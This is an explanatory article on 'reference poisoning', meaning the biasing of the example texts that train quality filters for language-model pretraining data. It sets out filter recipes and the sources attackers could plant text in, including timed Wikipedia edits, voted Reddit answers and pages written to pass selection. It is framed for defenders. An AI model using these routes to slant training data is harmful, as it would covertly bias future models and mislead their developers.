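# Poisoning the reference texts that teach quality filters what good text is

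## How a small set of examples decides what a web crawl keeps

Developers of large language models take most of their training text from web crawls, bulk copies of web pages that a program collects by following links. They discard most of the crawled text, and decide what to keep partly by using a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how much it looks like a chosen body of good text (the reference corpus) rather than ordinary crawl text. Reference poisoning means deliberately changing or adding reference texts so that the classifier trained on them scores crawl pages differently.

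As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an end-to-end demonstration of this attack on a filter that selects data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The attack is still worth taking seriously because of how these filters work and the results of experiments on related problems.

### Before the classifier runs

Most open pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, mention boilerplate, navigation text, advertisements and duplicated material in the raw data. So a pipeline starts with text extraction, which pulls the readable text out of a page's HTML code. The choice of tool matters. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of each page, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that this version is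 about twice as long as the output of stricter extractors, with menus and copyright lines making up much of the extra text.

Rule-based filters come next. They drop pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive, along with sites on a blocklist and, in an English pipeline, pages in other languages. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, reports 252.6 billion documents at the start, 38.8 billion after the rules and 9.7 billion after deduplication. More than 96 percent of the documents were removed before the quality classifier scored any.

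The rules can remove useful text. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a standard set of them would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the mathematics, code and science web text that the company ended up using, so it sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject separately. The rules also let through a good deal of poor text, because counting symbols can't show whether a tidy paragraph is worth learning from. Gowtham and colleagues describe much of what survives as clean in syntax but shallow in meaning. The quality classifier is used to sort the text that the rules keep.

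### The DCLM recipe

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a 2024 benchmark for comparing ways of building training sets. Its pool holds 200 billion documents, about 240 trillion tokens, all from Common Crawl before 2023. Li and colleagues settled on a filter simple enough to describe in full.

The filter was trained on 200,000 positive examples, the texts labelled good, and 200,000 negative ones. OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, supplied 100,000 of the positive examples. The rest, presumably the other 100,000, came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its highest-voted answer, so Reddit users' votes helped to choose the reference corpus. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based filtering. They represented ordinary crawl text, and some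 of them are surely fine, since nobody had judged them bad.

On these 400,000 texts they trained fastText, a fast classifier that averages learned vectors for words and short word sequences (here single words and adjacent pairs) and applies a linear decision to the average. Because the decision is linear, each word or pair in effect carries a single learned number, *a*, and a page containing *n* of them gets

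score = σ((a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the estimated probability that the page belongs with the positives. A word pair that turns up often among the positives and rarely among the negatives tends to end up with a high *a*, and then every page that uses the pair gains a little. That is how a small reference corpus reaches pages its compilers never looked at. Nothing in the formula concerns whether a page is true, who wrote it or which site it sits on.

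Finally, they scored every remaining page and kept the top 10 percent. This share is the filter's keep fraction, *k*. Keep fractions of 15 and 20 percent produced models with lower average benchmark scores. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-off as a score of 0.018, so a page passes even if the classifier gives it only about a 2 percent chance of belonging with the positives.

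There is one positive example here for every million documents in the raw pool, so a small file has a large influence on what the filter keeps. Developers have clear reasons to accept this, since the filter improves models and runs quickly. In two 7-billion-parameter training runs with the same settings, Li and colleagues found that adding the fastText filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 25.5 to 38.3 percent, where guessing gives 25. The *FLUX* team's fastText classifier processed 100 billion tokens in half an hour, while a 110-million-parameter BERT-type neural classifier needed more than 21 hours.

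*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses "quality" as a technical term for how useful a classifier predicts a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks pages by density ratio, which is how common a kind of text is in the reference corpus divided by how common it is in the crawl. A page therefore scores well partly for being unlike the crawl. Li and colleagues found that people's quality ratings had only limited value for picking out good training data, which suggests that a defender who read through a sample of kept pages might not notice that a filter had gone wrong.

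The recipe dates from 2024, but some groups still run its original classifier exactly as released. The *FLUX* pipeline, from the company BluBridge, applied it to a crawl from the end of 2025 alongside another fastText classifier and kept any page that either one accepted. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* uses it as one of ten classifiers to score pages, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a filter that works well at web scale.

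Other groups keep the design but train their own classifiers. *Olmo 3* reused OpenHermes and ELI5 and added two collections of chatbot conversations. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses 100,000 positive examples per language and an equal number of negative ones, and replaces fastText with a small neural network.

Reusing a classifier and retraining it carry different security risks. Activity on Reddit today cannot alter a copy of the 2024 classifier, but every copy retains the effects of any poisoned text in its original reference corpus. Retraining on newly collected texts gives attackers another opportunity to poison the classifier.

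*Olmo 3* also uses the score to decide how many copies of a page enter training. Its pipeline sorts the crawl into 24 topics, ranks pages by score within each topic, and sets the number of copies by rank. In the report's illustrative curve, the bottom 40 percent of the text is dropped and the top 5 percent appears seven times. A higher score can therefore increase the number of copies even for a page that already passes.

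### Filters without a positive-against-negative classifier

A perplexity filter needs reference texts but no negative examples. The developer trains a language model on the reference texts and measures how well it predicts each crawl page, token by token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A page with low perplexity reads like the reference texts, and the filter keeps the pages with the lowest values. Li and colleagues tested a version that used a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. On their main average of 22 tasks, it scored 29.0, compared with 30.2 for fastText and 27.5 with no model-based filter. It ranked third among the filters they compared, just behind a related method that scored 29.2. Someone who changed the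 reference texts would change which pages get low perplexity, so in principle the attack also works on this filter.

The other common variant replaces the reference corpus with a large model's scores. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filtered dataset, the developers had Llama 3 70B score sampled web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce those scores across the whole crawl. This variant has no reference corpus to tamper with, but its standard of quality depends on the scoring instructions and the large model's scoring tendencies, which have their own problems. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three people rate each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. They had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most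 when the text was restyled, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

For each subject, Reflection AI uses a large model to score a random sample of thousands of pages from 0 to 4. The company then uses those scores to compare candidate filters.

### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

Suppose a supplement seller wants future language models to train on more enthusiastic text about an ingredient. The seller could publish a few thousand pages praising it and hope that they end up in a training set. This would poison the model's own training text. The model learns from words the attacker wrote, so the attack works only to the extent that those words get into the training set.

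If a quality classifier rejects the pages, the seller could rewrite them until they pass. This is filter evasion, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested something very similar. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers of the FineWeb-Edu type. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the usual threshold of 3, the three classifiers admitted roughly 5 to 7 percent of the rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or lower. They call their figures approximate because the rewriting was automatic and sometimes sloppy, but average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so the direction is hard to dispute.

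Reference poisoning targets the examples instead. If the seller could get favourable passages about the ingredient into the reference corpus, a classifier trained on it might treat their vocabulary as a mark of quality and let through more enthusiastic pages written by other people. The seller's own passages need not appear in the filtered dataset. In the DCLM recipe, the reference texts are used only to train the classifier, and the output consists of crawl pages.

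To detect reference poisoning, a defender has to inspect the filter's reference texts, a few hundred thousand documents that the developer may not have kept. Evasion and training-text poisoning leave the attacker's pages in the corpus, where someone could in principle find them. Reference poisoning instead makes the filter keep extra pages that are genuine and written by people with no part in the scheme.

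One edit can serve two of these attacks at once. Llama 1's crawl filter used Wikipedia as its reference, as Nait Saada and colleagues note, and the model also trained on Wikipedia directly. A false sentence in the encyclopedia could therefore have reached the model as training text and also very slightly shifted the filter's standard for good text.

### What an attacker might want

The most obvious aim is to raise a topic's keep rate, the share of its pages that pass the filter. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1 percent of the crawl (its crawl share, π) and the filter keeps 10 percent of all pages. If the topic passes at the average rate, it also makes up 0.1 percent of the filtered text, counted in pages. If its keep rate rises to 30 percent, its share triples to 0.3 percent, and other pages drop out because the filter keeps a fixed fraction. A filter with a fixed score threshold, like the one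 in *FLUX*, would keep more pages instead.

The pipeline in *Olmo 3* sets the share of each topic separately and compares pages only with others on the same topic, so an attacker should gain nothing by raising the scores of a whole topic evenly. The attacker could still gain by raising the scores of pages that take one side of an argument within the topic.

An attacker could also target a style, such as a house voice or the phrasing of one political camp. fastText seems well suited to detecting style, since it uses only words and word pairs. Favouring a particular set of sites is harder because the classifier receives a page's text without its address, so the sites could gain only through wording that their pages share. Li and colleagues tried to prevent an accidental version of this when they tested Wikipedia as a reference corpus. They deleted the section titles "See Also" and "References",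 at least one of which appears in 90 percent of articles, so that the classifier would rely on the articles' content. They did not report how large the effect would have been with the titles left in.

An attacker might also want to make the filter worse in general, perhaps to set back a competitor. Going by DCLM's MMLU figures, a classifier no better than random choice would lose roughly the whole gain from 25.5 to 38.3 percent. But developers should notice damage on that scale early, since they routinely train small models to compare candidate datasets before committing to a large run. Increasing a topic's share of the text from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would probably not change scores on the same benchmarks.

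## Listing the reference sources and who can change them

All of those aims depend on getting text into the reference corpus, so a defender should first list the corpus's sources. For each source, the list should record who can write to it, its rule for admitting text, when its contents stop changing, how the developer samples from it, and which pipelines have used it. Short labels are too vague, because "Wikipedia" can mean encyclopedia articles or the outside pages they cite, and "books" covers both a publisher's edited list and novels that only the author read before they went online.

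The inventory should include how each source is sampled, because a source's size alone does not determine its share of the filter's training examples. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining data, rebuilt an earlier filter with positive examples drawn in equal thirds from Wikipedia, a set of web pages and a set of books. Under that design, a text planted in the smallest collection is more likely to be picked as an example than one planted in the largest.

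### Wikipedia articles and the pages they cite

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, usually without prior approval. A change gets into the reference text if it is still there when somebody takes a snapshot, a fixed copy of the encyclopedia at one moment. The next section covers measurements of how often bad edits last that long.

OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists Wikipedia among the positive examples for the classifier that filtered Common Crawl. *CCNet* (2019), an open pipeline for cleaning crawls, uses Wikipedia for a perplexity filter instead. It trains language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages, then splits each language's crawl pages into three equal parts by perplexity. A pipeline that reuses the published models today depends on Wikipedia as it stood in 2019 or earlier.

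Wikipedia text also helps decide which pages count as English. *CCNet* keeps a page only if a fastText classifier identifies its language with a score above 0.5. That classifier was trained on Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a public collection of sentences written and translated by volunteers) and the news site SETimes. *Olmo 3* also uses a ready-made fastText language identifier, well before its quality classifier runs. An attacker probably has little to gain here, since telling English from Turkish leaves little room for bias, but the inventory should still include this dependency.

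The evidence for three other pipelines is second-hand. Nait Saada and colleagues name Wikipedia and books as the references for two Google models, GLaM and PaLM, and for the open dataset RedPajama. *Data Caricatures* gives a more detailed recipe for PaLM: Wikipedia, OpenWebText (a set of pages linked from Reddit) and the books in RedPajama. But PaLM came out in 2022 and RedPajama in 2023, so an inventory that lists this recipe as PaLM's own will have at least the books wrong. The recipe probably belongs to a later imitation of PaLM's filter.

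LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, has a similar problem. Nait Saada and colleagues list its reference only as Wikipedia, which could mean Wikipedia's articles or the pages they cite. The common understanding is that Meta used the cited pages, training a classifier to separate them from pages picked at random, and that Llama 3 kept a similar test. A defender who relies on this should confirm it in Meta's own reports, because different people control the articles and the cited pages.

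If the positives are cited pages, Wikipedia editors decide which pages qualify, but the owner of each outside site decides what the page contains. The owner can rewrite the page without editing Wikipedia, so the volunteers who watch the article for bad edits would see no change. The links and the text are also collected separately. The links come from a Wikipedia snapshot, and the text is whatever the crawler found at those addresses, perhaps months earlier or later. On this reading, a false sentence in an article would not have affected LLaMA's classifier, but a new citation could have given it a new positive example.

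### Pages that Reddit users voted for

WebText, which OpenAI built for GPT-2, consists of web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Site owners write the pages, Reddit users post the links, and voters determine which links qualify, sometimes without opening them. The rule was a reasonable way to find pages that somebody thought worthwhile, and it let OpenAI assemble a large collection without hiring readers. However, someone trying to get a page included could easily reach three karma.

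WebText had two jobs in GPT-3's filter. It was one of the sets of positive examples, alongside Wikipedia and a corpus of books, and it also helped to decide how strict the filter would be. Instead of keeping a fixed top share, the developers drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small values and now and then a large one. They kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the page's score. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page works out as

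P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page that scores 0.9 has about a 42 percent chance of getting in, a page that scores 0.5 has a 2.6 percent chance, and a page that scores zero has a 1 in 512 chance. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the developers chose the exponent, 9, to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. Changes to WebText could therefore have affected both the scores and the strictness of the filter, and an inventory that lists only positive examples would miss the second effect.

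Outsiders cannot inspect the reference texts because, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) notes, OpenAI published none of the data or models behind this filter. That study instead used OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training set of the same name, uses OpenWebText2 as the only source of positive examples for its crawl filter. The developers also tried the whole Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, but found that it made the classifier less sensitive. The final filter kept about 24 percent of the pages it scored. Using only OpenWebText2 looks reasonable on performance grounds, but it meant that Reddit's voters alone controlled what entered the reference corpus.

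### Books

The GPT-3 report's account of filtering describes the third set of positives only as "our web books corpus". That phrase could cover books with quite different exposure to poisoning. Project Gutenberg mostly holds old books whose copyright has expired, and volunteers prepare the texts. An attacker would find it hard to add a new book, and most of the original authors are dead. BookCorpus, an earlier well-known dataset, came from Smashwords, a site where authors upload their own work and nobody else has to approve the text. It is not public whether GPT-3's books were of this kind.

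The books used to train a filter are also hard to identify later. *Data Caricatures* rebuilt the filter attributed to PaLM but used Project Gutenberg in place of the book portion of RedPajama, which was no longer available. The rebuilt filter therefore learned from a different set of authors, most of them from another century. A developer who records only "books" and keeps no copy may later be unable to say which texts the filter learned from.

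### Answers, instructions and conversations

Most recent filters in the record use questions and answers rather than encyclopedias, mainly because of the DCLM recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses DCLM's classifier and adds a second one. Gowtham and colleagues tried DCLM's two sources of positive examples, ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5, in their Blu-WERP pipeline. *Olmo 3* and the MiniCPM Team's *MiniCPM4* (2025) include both sources in larger mixtures. A bad text in ELI5 could therefore reach several separately developed pipelines.

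Anyone with a Reddit account can write an ELI5 answer, subject to the forum's moderators, and vote on others. DCLM takes the highest-voted reply to each question, so the votes needed depend on the competing replies. Winning might take thousands of votes on a busy question but only a handful on a quiet one, so a defender can learn little about the weakest entries from the average vote count. *Olmo 3* draws on an ELI5 release from 2019, so the voting on its examples closed years ago.

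Developers may have reason to rely more on ELI5. *Quality Classifier Comparison*, a public log of training runs, tested several sets of positive examples by filtering 42 billion tokens of web text and training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the top 20 percent. It concluded that adding ELI5 helped more than adding OpenHermes. Posts from Stack Exchange, another site where users write and vote, gave the best result on one of the measures. These are brief notes on a few runs, but they show how a performance test can steer a team towards sources that the public writes without anyone raising the question of security.

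OpenHermes 2.5 is harder to trace. The developer known as Teknium released it in 2023, combining about a million examples from more than a dozen existing datasets, some of which include conversations between chatbots and members of the public. Nobody can edit the merged collection the way they can edit Wikipedia, but each source dataset had its own contributors and its own rule for what to include.

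A merged dataset inherits the weakest admission rule among its parts. If fifteen parts come from careful teams and one took whatever people submitted, an attacker needs only the last. The size of that part limits how much the attacker gets. The contamination rate, written ε, is the share of positive examples that an attacker controls. For a merged set it is a weighted average:

ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ

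where each *w* is one part's share of the positive examples and each ε on the right is the contaminated share of that part. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 of 200,000 positives from a merged collection, 5 percent of the collection came from open submissions, and an attacker wrote 2 percent of those. The developer should expect 5,000 openly submitted texts and 100 from the attacker, so ε is 0.05 percent. These shares are invented for the arithmetic. To fill in the real ones, the developer needs a label on every example saying which part it came from.

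Version numbers also matter, because two teams can both report using OpenHermes and have trained on substantially different texts. Nait Saada and colleagues list OpenHermes at 240,000 documents, a quarter of the size of version 2.5, which suggests that they used the original release.

Of the sources in this group, logged user conversations are the most open to outside contributors. *Olmo 3* confirms that its classifier used WildChat-1M and UltraChat-200k as positive examples. Language models generated the UltraChat dialogues, but WildChat contains real conversations, which its makers collected by offering free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to keep the logs. Users wrote their side of each conversation and could influence the chatbot's side by asking for a particular kind of text. Unlike ELI5 answers, these conversations did not need votes to be included. The makers did process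 the logs before release, and *Olmo 3* used a fixed version from 2024, so new conversations cannot change that copy.

The test suite that *Olmo 3* uses to guide development includes the same two chat collections. One of its measures, masked perplexity, checks how well a model predicts the harder tokens in UltraChat and WildChat text. If somebody had planted material in WildChat, it might have pulled the filter towards similar pages, and a model trained on those pages might then have done slightly better on this measure. That is an inference, and one measure would not have decided much in a suite of 43 tasks. But a developer who wants a test to catch a bad reference corpus should build the test from other text.

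The inventory should also cover the reference sources for filters on narrow subjects. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) trained a classifier for web pages about code on documentation from package registries such as npm and PyPI, public sites where programmers download shared software. Anyone can open an account there and publish a package with its own documentation. The mathematics classifier took its positive examples from OpenWebMath, a filtered selection from Common Crawl. Each classifier used 500,000 positive examples, more than twice as many as DCLM's general filter.

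### Crawl pages that a model labelled

When a large language model picks the good examples, they usually come from the crawl. Anyone who publishes a web page can then write a candidate, which is included if the model scores it high enough. Some pipelines use the scores to build an ordinary reference corpus, whereas FineWeb-Edu trains its classifier to predict the scores themselves. Gowtham and colleagues tested using every page that Llama 3.3 70B scored at 3 or more out of 5 as a positive example, and *MiniCPM4* includes texts with scores above 4 in its mixture.

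This is less open than it sounds, because the developer usually labels only a small sample. If the sample is random, any one page has almost no chance of being in it, and an attacker would need to control a sizeable share of the crawl to control a sizeable share of the labels. Most of this protection comes from the random sampling, so it weakens if the developer samples from a short list of sites or looks for pages of a certain type.

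Labels can also pass through more than one model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish pipeline in which a large model scored about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a BERT-type classifier on those scores. This classifier matched the exact score 70.7 percent of the time and came within one point 93.9 percent of the time, but at 96.5 documents a second it was too slow for production. So the developers used about 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions to train a fastText classifier, which ran about 90 times faster.

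The fast and slow classifiers agreed 94.4 percent of the time on text that the slow one had not seen before. This shows that the fast classifier copies the slow one well, which includes reproducing its mistakes, although the developers describe the result as a speed-up with no loss of accuracy. There were 80 derived decisions for every document that the large model scored, so a consistent error in the first 6,000 labels could end up in many thousands of the later ones. An inventory that lists only the 480,000 derived decisions would omit the 6,000 labels they came from.

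### When a filter chooses its own examples

To build the training set for Blu-WERP's second fastText configuration, Gowtham and colleagues started with about a million crawl documents and the training questions from established benchmarks. They compared every document with the benchmark questions using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The most similar 10 percent, about 90,000 documents, became the positive examples, and a random 90,000 from the rest became the negatives. Gowtham and colleagues also describe the positives as the highest-scoring part of their own dataset, but the scores are these similarities, not ratings from an earlier quality classifier.

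Crawl pages became reference texts here because they resembled exam questions, though no filter was trained on its own selections. An outsider can read those questions and publish a page written to pass the selection step, and that page can then help train the classifier. Filter evasion and reference poisoning therefore start to overlap. The method also scored highest of the four the team compared, averaging 53.8 on benchmarks against 51.4 for the OpenHermes and ELI5 version. Some of that lead may come from selecting text that resembles the tests, but other teams will still notice the score.

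*MiniCPM4* describes a clear case of self-selection. After a first round of training, its developers trained the next version of the classifier on pages that the current version had labelled positive and negative. They also checked seed data by measuring its effect on a small model, a safeguard that a later section examines. Without some outside check, the next version can learn the current version's errors as correct labels.

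In the earlier example, a topic makes up 0.1 percent of the crawl and 0.3 percent of the filtered text, after a filter that keeps 10 percent of pages. If the next round draws its positives from the filtered text and its negatives from the raw crawl, the topic is three times as common among the positives. If the negatives are instead the pages that the first classifier rejected, the topic's share among them is 0.078 percent, and the ratio rises to nearly 3.9. Either way, the training data bias the second classifier towards the topic, although nobody has changed a reference text since the first round. This bias could grow, hold steady or fade over further rounds, depending on how strongly each classifier responds and how much fresh material the developer mixes in. Nobody appears to have measured this for a poisoned pretraining filter.

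*MiniCPM4* also uses text selected by its classifier to seed synthetic training data, so an error in the filter could affect that data too.

One team's output can also become another team's reference corpus. Gowtham and colleagues trained another classifier on three levels of quality. The top level came from three datasets that other groups had already filtered: Ultra-FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and the best part of Nemotron-CC. Ultra-FineWeb was produced by the MiniCPM Team's filter, which was trained partly on OpenHermes and ELI5. Votes on Reddit could therefore have had some effect, presumably a faint one, on a classifier whose listed sources do not include Reddit. This version scored 49.5, the lowest of the four, so its developers had little reason to adopt it.

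The list should include negative examples as a separate entry. *MiniCPM4* draws its English negatives from FineWeb, C4, Dolma, The Pile and RedPajama. The Pile contains OpenWebText2, so some of the pages used as positive examples for one filter may have been used as negative examples for another. An attacker who can add to the negatives could also lower a topic's scores to suppress it.

The table puts the main entries together. An asterisk marks a use that rests on later accounts rather than the pipeline's own report.

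| Source | Who can write to it | What admits a text | When it freezes | How developers sampled it | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Almost anyone | Surviving until the snapshot | Date of the snapshot | One part of a mixture in GPT-3; one model per language in CCNet | GPT-3, CCNet (perplexity), GLaM\*, PaLM\*, RedPajama\* |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Owners of the cited sites | An editor's citation | Links at the snapshot, text at the crawl | Cited pages against random pages\* | LLaMA\*, Llama 3\* |
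| Reddit-linked pages (WebText, OpenWebText2) | Site owners; Reddit users post the links | At least three karma for WebText | Date of collection | Mixed with other sources in GPT-3, alone in the Pile | GPT-3, the Pile |
| Books | Authors; volunteers at Project Gutenberg | Ranges from expired copyright to the author's own upload | Date of collection | One part of a mixture | GPT-3, GLaM\*, PaLM\*, RedPajama\* |
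| ELI5 answers | Anyone with a Reddit account | Most votes among the replies, in DCLM | 2019 release, for Olmo 3 | Presumably 100,000 in DCLM | DCLM, GneissWeb, Olmo 3, MiniCPM4, Blu-WERP |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Contributors to each merged dataset | The weakest rule among the parts | 2023 release | 100,000 in DCLM | DCLM, GneissWeb, Olmo 3, MiniCPM4, Blu-WERP |
| WildChat conversations | Users of a free chatbot | Consent to logging, then the makers' processing | 2024 release | Added to ELI5, OpenHermes and UltraChat | Olmo 3 |
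| Crawl pages labelled by a large model | Anyone who publishes a web page | The model's score | When the developer labels the sample | About 6,000 documents in MoganBert-TR | FineWeb-Edu, GneissWeb, MiniCPM4, MoganBert-TR, a Blu-WERP variant |
| Crawl pages similar to benchmarks | Anyone who publishes a web page | Top 10 percent by similarity | When the developer ranks the pages | About 90,000 documents | Blu-WERP's second configuration |
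| A filter's earlier output | Anyone who publishes a web page | The previous classifier's decision | Each training round | New examples for the next round | MiniCPM4 |

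## Judging how exposed Wikipedia is

Wikipedia is the reference source with the best evidence on exposure, because it publishes a dated record of its edits that outsiders can use to check how long a bad one lasted. Some bad edits stay up for only a few minutes but still get into a snapshot that copies the article in that time. Other bad text lasts for years because nobody notices it, or because the people who notice can't get it removed. The outside pages that articles cite can change too.

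A defender should judge these problems separately, because quick reverting helps a lot against crude vandalism but much less against plausible text, and editors can't control other people's websites. The cases below show how much bad text Wikipedia has carried and for how long, though there is no public evidence that anyone behind them was trying to influence a quality classifier.

### Vandalism caught in a snapshot

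Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how often a malicious edit would survive long enough to enter a snapshot. They thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to time the response, so they searched the comments on edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that editors use when they revert something. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. On English Wikipedia, about half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, but roughly 32 percent took more than an hour.

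That delay matters because of how the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, made its snapshots. It published the schedule and copied articles in a regular order, so outsiders could predict fairly well when it would copy a given article. It also copied whatever text was live, without waiting for editors to review recent changes. If an editor reverted a bad edit an hour after the copy was made, the snapshot kept the bad text permanently.

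Carlini and colleagues used the predictability and the delays to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into a snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. They call this conservative because they assumed the worse case for the attacker wherever they were unsure when Wikimedia had copied an article, and they allowed only one attempt per article. But the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast anyone can edit and its bans on IP addresses, which they expect to keep a real attacker below 6.5 percent.

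Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a study of poisoned training text rather than poisoned filters, describe 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia as modifiable. That figure is closer to an average success rate for a single well-timed edit than to the share of the encyclopedia that somebody could rewrite. An attacker would have to edit every article to reach 6.5 percent of them. Moás and Lopes (2023), in *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles*, count over 6.6 million English articles in April 2023 and put Wikipedia's editing rate in 2022 at 5.7 edits per second, or about 490,000 a day. A snapshot took nearly a day to make, so the attacker would need to make more than 13 times the normal number of edits in that time, from accounts that nobody blocked.

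For a quality classifier, the more useful number is the contamination rate, ε. If the developer samples articles at random,

ε ≈ w × m / N

where *w* is Wikipedia's share of the positive examples, *m* is the number of articles that carry the attacker's text in the snapshot, and *N* is the number of articles in the edition. Suppose an attacker makes bad edits to 10,000 different English articles and 6.5 percent of the edits get in. Then *m* is 650, and a reference corpus of 100,000 random English articles should contain about ten of them, an ε of 0.01 percent. If Wikipedia supplies only a third of the positives, the expected number falls to about three.

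This calculation could be too high or too low. It counts a whole article as the attacker's even if the edit added one sentence to a long and otherwise good text, which overstates the contamination. It also assumes random sampling, which could make the estimate too low. If a developer draws on a short, predictable list of articles, an attacker has far fewer articles to target, and ε could be far higher for the same number of edits.

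Smaller editions are often more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of them had higher estimates than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. They were often higher mainly because a small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. The researchers stress that rates this high are unlikely ever to occur, again because of IP bans and rate limits.

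A low estimate is weak evidence that an edition is safe. In languages with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the data left the copying times so uncertain that the method could give only a very low lower bound. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages other than English, where they have fewer alternatives. In a perplexity filter like *CCNet*'s, Wikipedia is the only reference for each language, so *w* is 1.

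### What has changed in the snapshots

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikimedia's researchers and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review. The researchers acknowledged the problem. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, but apparently for other reasons.

English Wikipedia snapshots used to start on the 1st and 20th of each month. In January 2026 Wikimedia dropped the second run and published files from a new export system alongside the old ones, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. Wikimedia's engineers described the new files as more stable. An earlier entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), lists the aims as guaranteeing levels of service and retiring the old export. Neither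 entry mentions random order, a review period or poisoning.

Dropping the mid-month snapshot gives an attacker fewer chances each year. It does little to protect a developer who needs only one snapshot, because that snapshot still comes out on a known schedule.

Developers may also not know which of the two systems they are using. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page labels the old XML files of page text as deprecated and directs readers to the new export. But an engineer explained in the task tracker that the label applied only to certain files and that Wikimedia had no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles. The 2023 estimates probably still give a fair idea of the risk in that file. They may not apply to the new export, which builds its files from a stored copy of Wikipedia's content and may set each article's cut-off time differently. The inventory should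 therefore record both the date of a snapshot and the export it came from.

### Text that nobody reverts

The measurements above cover only edits that somebody reverted, so they leave out false statements that stay up. Moás and Lopes report that editors revert only 8.1 percent of edits, and take this as a sign that vandalism is fairly uncommon. That may well be right, but the rate would also be low if editors missed many bad edits.

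Text that stays on Wikipedia is the more serious problem for a reference corpus. The attacker doesn't need to know when Wikimedia takes its snapshots, since every snapshot contains the text until someone removes it. A review period of a day or a week would not help if the reviewers had already accepted the text or had written it themselves.

Over about a decade, a small group of editors took control of the Croatian edition, including its reviewing, and introduced material that matched the narratives of the Croatian far right. Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) found deep-rooted bias and disinformation and called the takeover "project capture". Editors from elsewhere had complained through the Wikimedia volunteers' process for settling disputes across editions, but this did not fix the problem. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers,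 quotes the report's conclusion that this failure pointed to a significant weakness in global governance.

A developer who took a Croatian snapshot at any time during those years would have trained on the group's text. Comparing two snapshots taken a year apart would not have exposed the problem, because both would have had the same slant. A filter trained on this text would most likely prefer the vocabulary of one political camp, although nobody appears to have measured this effect.

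Scots Wikipedia filled up with bad Scots without any apparent malice. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that much of the edition was the work of an American teenager who didn't speak Scots. According to press reports at the time, he had written more than 20,000 articles, roughly a third or more of the edition, largely by putting English into invented or dictionary-derived spellings. He had been doing this openly for years. Very few fluent speakers were editing, and people who couldn't read Scots had no reason to doubt him.

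*m/N* for Scots was at least several thousand times higher than in the English example above. A filter that learned "good Scots" from the edition would have learned one person's mistakes. The same text may have affected language identification, since *CCNet* used a ready-made fastText identifier that covers Scots and was trained partly on Wikipedia. A small edition can be easy to dominate, even for someone who doesn't intend an attack.

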